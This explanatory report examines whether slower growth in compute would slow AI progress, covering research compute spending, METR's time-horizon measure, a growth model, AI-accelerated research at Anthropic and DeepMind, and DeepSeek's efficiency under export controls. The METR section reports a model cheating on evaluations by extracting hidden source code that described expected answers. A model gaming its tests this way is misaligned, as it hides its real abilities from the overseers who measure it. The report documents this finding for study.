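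A method can be found with little compute and still depend on scale for most of its value. The idea for the Transformer did not come from growth in compute, but that growth turned it from a good translation model into the basis of the AI industry. The effect of a freeze on discovery depends on how well researchers can use small runs to predict which ideas will work in large ones. The commenter notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller. Another commenter, who considered GPT-4.5 a failure, asked in reply whether OpenAI had predicted that too.

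It often seems hard to predict from a small training run how well a method will work in a large one. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The opposite error may be worse, because a method that looks useless in a small run may never be tried in a large one. Josephson adds that the meaning of "small" has changed. A test on a few hundred of the latest chips is small for a leading company but far more than most academics can afford.

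Ilya Sutskever draws on the same history to argue for a new age of research. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that the original Transformer experiments used no more than 64 chips of the time. He thinks scaling led every company to do the same thing, so there are now more companies than ideas. He argued that research needs some compute, but that it is far from obvious that it needs the largest amount ever assembled. He accepted that more compute helps a company build the best possible system from ideas it already has.

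If Sutskever is right, pausing the growth of training runs would do little harm to discovery and might even help by freeing researchers to try something else. The Transformer is good evidence that one very important idea took little compute to test. It is weaker evidence of how many other ideas researchers had to test and discard before finding it, and most of the compute now seems to go into that kind of testing.

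### Where the research compute goes

Epoch AI estimated, mainly from press reports, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest, about two-thirds of its total compute spending that year, paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that it never released.

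Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026, which let Denain and Wu repeat the calculation. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, though both companies spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did. MiniMax's share fits the expectation that followers need fewer experiments because they can copy what has already worked, but Z.ai's does not.

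These estimates are of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than a long final run does. The OpenAI figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI had spread its research costs over several years. Even so, final runs would make up half of the $5 billion only if they cost about five times as much as estimated.

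A company can spend more on research compute without making its final training runs larger, as OpenAI did in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* found that the final run shrank from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, while OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. GPT-5 is therefore an example of progress with a smaller final run but more compute for research.

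A company that stopped enlarging its final runs could move the money into experiments and might find better methods faster. A company short of chips or cash would have to cut both. Whitfill and colleagues have this second case in mind when they assume that finding better methods takes compute. The spending figures make that assumption plausible, but they don't show how much less compute would slow discovery, since some of these experiments may add very little. The commenter who disputed Josephson's history guessed that with the same researchers and a fifth of the compute, methods would improve about half as fast.

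### Reinforcement learning and the ideas still to come

Almost all of this evidence concerns pre-training loss, while much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and other work done after pre-training. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Developers publish too little about the compute they use after pre-training for outsiders to work out a reliable yearly trend.

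Forethought thinks it rather likely that reinforcement learning also depends strongly on scale. The method strengthens whatever the model did when it succeeded, so a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Several studies have also found that small models stop improving much sooner than large ones. But no one has yet measured the compute-equivalent gain of reinforcement learning at different scales. This would be hard, because the main benefit is probably better performance on tasks unlike those the model trained on, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

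The gain from mixture-of-experts may also depend on scale more than Gundlach and colleagues allowed. They treated it as a constant twofold, but Forethought cites two studies in which it rises with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other estimates a twentyfold gain at 10^20. A commenter on the MIT group's summary, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, suggests that some comparisons underestimate the gain because they train mixture-of-experts and standard models on the same amount of text, although a mixture-of-experts model needs more text for each parameter it uses.

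Some gains shrink as training runs grow. Forethought mentions a paper's claim that removing poor text from the training data helps small runs but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If better data accounts for as much of recent progress as Millidge believes, it matters a great deal whether the same is true of other ways of improving data, but so far there is little evidence either way.

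Slow progress at fixed compute in the past does not guarantee that future progress will be slow either. Forethought describes each level of compute as making a new set of improvements possible. On one reading, progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, so a compute freeze would slow progress more than they expect. On the other, the improvements available at pre-2025 levels of compute are weak evidence about those available now, which could include one as important as the Transformer. Forethought does not choose between these readings, but notes that if most gains depend on scale, a cap on the size of training runs would hold back progress more than earlier estimates implied.

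The first reading has somewhat more support. In the record that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, one change of architecture accounted for most of the progress over more than a decade, and the many smaller improvements added little. But a single event is a poor basis for estimating how often such events happen. It is also a reason to doubt any smooth forecast, because progress at fixed compute might be very small for years and then jump.

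### Whether current approaches are enough

Many researchers think a change on that scale is necessary for AGI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI.

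The question was whether scaling current approaches would be sufficient for AGI. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect larger models to keep improving for years, or expect the missing ideas to need enormous computers, so the result doesn't show that scaling can no longer improve models, although people often cite it as evidence of this. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were only a few months old at the time, and a respondent could have seen reinforcement learning on that scale as part of the existing method or as the start of a new one.

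Large advances since then have not settled the question. Epoch AI's capabilities index kept rising while companies changed both their training methods and their budgets, so its rise doesn't separate the effects of the two. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes an analysis of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. The analysis attributes 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to scale, and finds that companies' own techniques matter more for models further back. This seems to count against Sutskever's view, but such an analysis would also attribute to scale the gains from any method that works better with more compute, even if the method was harder to come by than the compute.

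The leading companies' budgets suggest that they do not regard compute as plentiful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Part of that will go to serving customers rather than to research. Sutskever would probably reply that companies buy compute because it is the one input they know how to buy.

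## What slower growth in compute would do to capability

A slowdown in compute could hold back progress in two ways. Training runs would grow more slowly, and researchers could run fewer experiments to learn how to make training more efficient. Whitfill and colleagues model both effects but assume that neither people nor AI systems can make up for a shortage of compute. AI has since taken on much of the research at some leading companies, which gives new reason to question that assumption.

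### What the time horizon measures

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed on the short tasks and fail on the long ones, so a curve fitted to the results shows the chance of success falling as the human working time rises. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon, which matters more to someone who needs reliable work, is shorter.

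A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish its work in minutes. The horizon also does not show that the model can replace a person for a working day, because most of the tasks used to measure it have a clear goal and a result that a program can check.

### From compute to the time horizon

The model begins with the assumption that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

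where Y is the 50 per cent time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods, and F is some function that nobody needs to specify yet. Over any short period,

growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

where s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by one per cent. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.454. At that value, ten times the training compute with unchanged methods makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long (10^0.454).

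Growth here means the logarithmic rate. If compute grows fourfold a year and its growth rate halves, it then grows twofold a year.

The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional rate of improvement, E^λ / A^β. With constant E, that rate falls as A rises. To keep it steady, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which gives

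growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Methods do not settle at this rate at once, but Whitfill and colleagues calculate that most of the adjustment takes months rather than years while compute is growing fast. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, the two results combine into

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Under the model, this can only happen if s is constant too. The last term is then multiplied by a fixed number, so horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

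At the seven-month doubling time of those years, a tenfold increase in the horizon takes 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months. If the growth rate of compute halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the tenfold increase takes about 46 months.

A complete freeze slows progress more in this model than in the earlier calculation, where progress continued at 44 per cent of its former pace because methods kept improving at a steady rate. Here, the rate of improvement falls towards zero once E stops growing. The horizon would keep lengthening, but each doubling would take longer than the one before.

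### The test on Llama and Qwen

If s is constant, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when horizon and compute are both plotted on logarithmic scales, and the slope should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

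A single slope fitted to all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906, meaning that compute explained about 91 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within each combination of model family and benchmark. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters differed between sizes. Whitfill and colleagues therefore used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same loss. Using that figure instead of actual compute raised R² to 0.949.

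This is a reasonable fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it uses only two model families, neither of which consists of reasoning models. The line still bends slightly at the top. A curve that lets s fall as compute grows fits better, with an R² of 0.972, and makes the forecast considerably worse.

The same slope gives another estimate of how fast methods improve. Whitfill and colleagues subtract the growth in training compute from the growth in effective compute needed to explain METR's trend, and get a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 37. Their estimate is close to Epoch AI's threefold, but theirs includes post-training.

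### The forecast

To model a plausible slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the same rate as before and that growth after 2030 would continue at its 2029–2030 pace. In this scenario, OpenAI's compute stays close to its historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

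The 50 per cent horizon then reaches one month of human work in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend. Higher milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. For example, if the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that was due in mid-2028 arrives six months late, and one that was due at the start of 2030 arrives two years late.

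With the bending curve, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and it is also uncertain whether OpenAI can raise the money for even this much compute.

### What METR has measured since

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

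Models reached a time horizon of a week of work one to two years ahead of the forecast, although the comparison is rough because METR has since changed its set of tasks. The forecast trend, with a doubling time of seven months, reaches a month of work in 2029 and so passes a week about 14 months earlier, between late 2027 and late 2028. At the current pace, the horizon would reach a month around the middle of 2027. If the growth rate halved now, returning to the pace of 2019–2025, it would get there in early 2028.

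Growth in compute does not seem to explain this acceleration. Shortening the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 nearly doubles the growth rate. If research compute had been growing about fourfold a year, it would have to grow about fifteenfold a year for its growth rate to rise in proportion. OpenAI's projected research spending was $9 billion in 2025, and its total compute spending was due to rise by about $33 billion in 2026. Even if all of that increase had gone into research and chips had become 1.4 times as cost-effective, its research compute would have grown less than sevenfold.

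So the number the model treats as fixed has probably risen. One possible reason is that developers moved compute into reinforcement learning, which may lengthen the horizon more per operation than pre-training does. This could speed up progress only for a while, because reinforcement learning's share of compute cannot exceed 100 per cent. Another is that AI has made research faster, which the model rules out by assumption.

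The measure has also become less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

Progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to the rest of research either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two exercises that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

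### Whether researchers can make up for compute

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues relax their main assumption by letting human researchers contribute to better methods alongside compute. They give labour about two-thirds of the weight and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Including researchers makes little difference because their number grows slowly and compute still determines the size of the training runs.

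AI labour could grow much faster. Under the same formula, if compute had been growing fourfold a year and its growth rate halved, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, AI would have to raise each researcher's output about fourfold every year.

Even this calculation assumes that labour and compute can replace each other to a certain degree. Economists measure that degree by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes one per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output.

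The table shows how much research effort rises when labour multiplies and compute stays fixed, under the standard formula with equal weights on both inputs.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the effort. The appendix in Whitfill and colleagues uses σ = 1.

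Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, using 27 yearly observations. As compute became far cheaper relative to wages, the companies shifted towards it so strongly that the estimate of σ was 2.58.

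Another estimate assumes that researchers must test ideas at close to the size of the largest models. It therefore counts how many experiments of that size a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The price of an operation fell over the decade, but the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

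The data cannot show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of frontier experiments the same every year, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. In Epoch AI's later figures, for 2024 and after, final training runs took between about 10 and 23 per cent of research compute depending on the company, which suggests that the ratio does vary.

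If the second estimate is right, more AI labour would not speed up discovery on its own. But if training runs and research compute both stopped growing, a company could still run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because each experiment would stop needing more compute. So even if labour and compute are strict complements, a slowdown in compute could harm the search for better methods less than Whitfill and colleagues' main model implies.

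Tom Davidson raised several objections to the idea of a compute bottleneck in a 2025 essay for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* A software intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems improve their own software without more hardware. One objection is that economists estimate σ from modest changes in the mix of workers and machines, so their estimates may be a poor guide to the effect of a hundredfold increase in labour. Davidson also argues that AI researchers could become better as well as more numerous, and a researcher with good judgement learns more from each experiment. A third objection is that as methods improve, experiments need less compute to reach a given level of performance, so the same chips can run more of them.

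The last of these works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments well below frontier size. If experiments have to keep up with the best models, better methods make both more powerful in the same proportion, and the number of experiments stays the same. This is a serious possibility because some gains depend on scale. The point about judgement is harder to dismiss, though METR's November results suggest that current models are weakest at judgement.

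Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, a software explosion is possible provided AI labour grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, it can happen only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve. A constant number of human researchers would then be enough to set it off, which they consider fairly implausible.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

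The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR staff examine internal data for eleven weeks and interview about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

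According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that to double the overall rate of progress, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as productive. If better methods and larger training runs normally contribute equally to effective compute, and training compute keeps its old growth rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments also count equally in finding those methods, and compute for experiments does not speed up, tripling the rate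 takes nine times the labour (3²). Cotra's range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten today because the easiest improvements are found first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that compute for experiments probably did speed up. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has every reason to buy more compute to test them. Ruling out faster growth in training compute, as METR did, does not rule this out. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

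labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour and Anthropic multiplies its research compute by the same factor, AI accounts for 55 per cent of the combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent means AI accounts for 44 per cent of the acceleration.

On this account, tripling the rate of software progress takes only three times the labour if research compute also triples. Without the extra compute, Anthropic's rate would have risen by a factor of 1.8 (3^0.55), and overall progress would have been about 1.4 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. Tadepalli's argument depends on whether Anthropic could get the compute without paying much more for it. If chips were scarce, the company would have bought less, and AI labour would account for more of the speed-up.

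Reports of how much code AI writes do little to resolve this. Thomas Kwa of METR has considered the case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If coding originally took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code produced. A larger increase would show that AI is also speeding up the other work, or that researchers now write code for ideas they would once have skipped. If they are coding ideas they would have skipped, the amount of code could rise a great deal without many more good ideas.

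METR has started on a controlled comparison, which is more trustworthy than self-reports because participants are randomly assigned. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the relevant kind of efficiency research, but participants could measure the program's running time directly, which favours AI. A researcher who has to wait days for a training run would gain less.

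Google DeepMind's evidence is more mixed. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

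By the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He did not claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

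The two statements are partly compatible. AI can be a major factor in progress even if the pace stays the same, especially if ideas are getting harder to find, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. But the statements give different explanations for some of the same models. The October report contained measurements, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, though it came too early to cover most of the Gemini 4 releases.

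### If compute growth slowed now

If DeepMind's October report describes most of the industry, progress still depends mainly on compute, and Whitfill and colleagues' model is a fair guide. A company that halved its compute growth could then expect its AI systems' time horizon to grow roughly half as fast.

If Cotra is right about Anthropic, AI labour has already grown enough to offset a considerable slowdown in the company's compute growth, at least for a time. METR found no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration over the next year, but that finding concerns a company whose compute is still growing. Much of the acceleration would disappear, if Tadepalli is right, as soon as research compute stopped keeping up with the researchers.

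AI labour also requires compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers a company can run equals its inference compute times the efficiency of its methods, divided by the compute each researcher needs. A shortage of chips therefore limits a company's AI workforce as well as its experiments. The company could move chips from serving customers to running more AI researchers, but it would lose revenue.

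With a fixed supply of chips, the AI workforce can grow only through efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better methods. They let the same compute supply more AI work, and they shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do. If the tasks are complements, the remaining human tasks soon limit the gains from more AI work, because even a thousand AI assistants have to wait for the person who decides what to try next. A company that used its efficiency gains only to run today's models more cheaply would get many more assistants, but it would not shorten that wait.

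## What happened when developers turned to efficiency

Forecasts of a compute slowdown depend on quantities that nobody knows well, so this section looks at what developers did when they economised. OpenAI made cheaper versions of GPT-4, DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on restricted chips, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Each episode is a kind of natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher change the variable being studied. The evidence is weak, however, because chips, methods and competition were changing at the same time.

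### Cheaper versions of GPT-4

tmychow writes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that for almost two years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI released only models smaller than GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues write that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. tmychow estimates that GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed about as well or better. tmychow attributes their performance to better text late in training, synthetic examples, and feedback from people and other models. Neither company publishes the size of its models, so the size estimates are based on prices and on how fast the models produce text.

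OpenAI seems to have saved compute on inference rather than on training. Based on reports of its size and training text, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates between 1 and 5 × 10^25 for GPT-4o. If both estimates are right, the smaller model used a similar amount of training compute, so it must have been trained on several times as much text. By the Chinchilla rule, that is an inefficient use of training compute, but it saves compute when the model is used. GPT-4 reportedly uses 280 billion parameters for each token, which takes 560 billion operations, while a model a quarter of that size needs 140 billion. After about 48 trillion tokens, the saving equals all the compute used to train GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that serves open-weight models, now processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

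Outsiders can't tell what OpenAI did with the chips this freed, but it did not cut back on training. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's final training run probably lasted from May to September 2024, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI released GPT-4o that May, so it was offering customers a cheap model while carrying out its largest training run so far.

Meanwhile, the best released models improved little on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used. These tests may exaggerate the stall, because they consisted of simple word problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs, and GPT-4o already scored 95.5 on a scale where 100 means the best result on every test.

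On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI assumes that training the first reasoning models took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train the models they started from, presumably GPT-4o and its smaller version. If so, this advance needed little extra training compute, though it needed much more compute at inference. The earlier efficiency gains probably helped, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts, and a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens for one answer. Doing either with a model of GPT-4's size would have cost several times as much.

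By this point, the best models were not the largest ones. Epoch AI notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used well over that amount but did not clearly beat its rivals. However, the compute figures for companies other than OpenAI are weak evidence. Epoch AI inferred its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10^25 operations, from benchmark scores, so it cannot show that Anthropic got more capability from its compute than other companies did.

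### DeepSeek under export controls

The United States began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanges data with other chips at less than half the speed. The US government banned the H800 too a year later, but DeepSeek already had some and trained V3 on 2,048 of them.

Part of DeepSeek's engineering dealt directly with the slow connections. According to its December 2024 technical report on V3, the company set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, sent each token to experts on at most four servers, and timed the transfers to overlap with calculation. It also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. V3's attention mechanism keeps a compressed record of earlier tokens. This method came from the previous model, V2, where it cut the memory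 needed for that record by 93 per cent compared with DeepSeek's first large model.

V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which at an assumed rent of $2 an hour comes to $5.576 million, the figure that made headlines. DeepSeek stated that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the cost of buying chips rather than renting them. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as Denain and Wu found at MiniMax and Z.ai, the research behind V3 would have used about $25 million to $45 million of compute. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had access to about 50,000 H100-generation chips.

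DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into a reasoning model, R1, which it released on 20 January 2025. An experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition for American school students. In a September 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of this whole stage at $294,000, for 147,000 chip-hours, on top of the cost of V3.

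A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value in a day, as investors worried that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. Cloutier and colleagues note that shares tied to AI spending soon recovered, and add, with some exaggeration, that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". On their tests, R1 scored 12.1 points behind o1, whereas Llama 2, the first strong open-weight model of the previous era, had started 35.8 points behind.

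The largest American companies continued to spend heavily. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centres in 2025 and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its capital spending plans to $85 billion. OpenAI and Google continued to improve their reasoning models, and DeepSeek did not match OpenAI's o1-preview until May 2025.

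### Whether the chip limits made DeepSeek efficient

If chip limits made DeepSeek unusually efficient, V3 should have needed less compute than the normal improvement in methods would predict. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022. V3 came out about 28 months later. At a threefold gain a year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen thirteenfold by then, and V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. V3 was also the better model, so the full gain was larger than sixfold, but the comparison leaves little for the chip limits to explain.

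A comparison with GPT-4o gives the idea more support. Seven months after GPT-4o's release, V3 nearly equalled it on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, with between a third and a fifteenth of the training compute. The usual trend would have only about halved the compute in that time. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to be cheap to run, which takes extra training compute, and it also handles images and sound. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly where the trend in costs would put it. He was a competitor and supported export controls, but the GPT-4 comparison gives his view some support.

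DeepSeek also had other companies' models to learn from. OpenAI said at the time that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said that it had not done so deliberately, though the web pages it used contained many answers from those models.

DeepSeek's own statements suggest that it was short of compute. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 paper on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model lagged behind the leading closed models in world knowledge because it had been trained with less compute, and that the company planned to scale up pre-training to close the gap. It was already scaling up post-training. V3's original post-training took about 0.2 per cent as many chip-hours as its pre-training, and the work on R1 took about 5.5 per cent.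 For V3.2, DeepSeek reported a post-training budget equal to more than 10 per cent of that for pre-training.

The evidence suggests that the export controls both encouraged some kinds of efficiency and held DeepSeek back. The work on slow connections is the clearest example of efficiency the controls encouraged, though much of it only recovered performance that the H800 lacked by design. Mixture-of-experts and compressed attention are less clearly a result of the controls, because they would have helped a company with unlimited chips too. The fair comparison is with what the same engineers would have done with more chips, and DeepSeek itself seems to think they would have built a more knowledgeable model.

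Other Chinese developers show that a company with limited hardware need not fall far behind, at least while there are models to follow. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the frontier, half the lag of Amazon's Ergo, even though Amazon can buy any chip it likes. Differences in skill and effort between companies can evidently outweigh differences in access to chips, so it is hard to judge the effect of export controls from how far behind any one company is.

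### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after training it with about ten times the compute of GPT-4. Many people found it disappointing. It did worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI seems to have thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet 3.6.

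tmychow checked whether pre-training had stopped working. Meta released eight Llama 3 language models within eight months of 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and presumably similar methods. tmychow drew a trend line through their benchmark scores, extended it to GPT-4.5's compute and found that GPT-4.5 was on the line or above it. Allowing for two years of better methods gave a similar result. A reader objected that post-training had also improved between the generations, so that only someone with the models as they stood before post-training could separate the two effects. This is a fair objection, but the test at least gives no sign that extra pre-training had stopped helping. GPT-4.5 looked weak mainly because reinforcement learning had produced larger gains for less money in the meantime.

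GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Until September 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Tripling post-training compute therefore added only about 2 per cent to the total, and with the new reasoning techniques it helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that uses them and costs $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train performs at least as well as an older-style model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train.

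According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more time, more experiments and more good training problems, and OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic to release something soon. Chips were also scarce. OpenAI had about 500,000 of them at the start of 2025, You estimated. Training a model with another hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4, to roughly 10^27 operations, would have used about half of them for three months, which he thought "would be pretty irresponsible" for a company with customers to serve and experiments to run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company could have made another giant model but would not have had the chips to serve everyone who wanted it.

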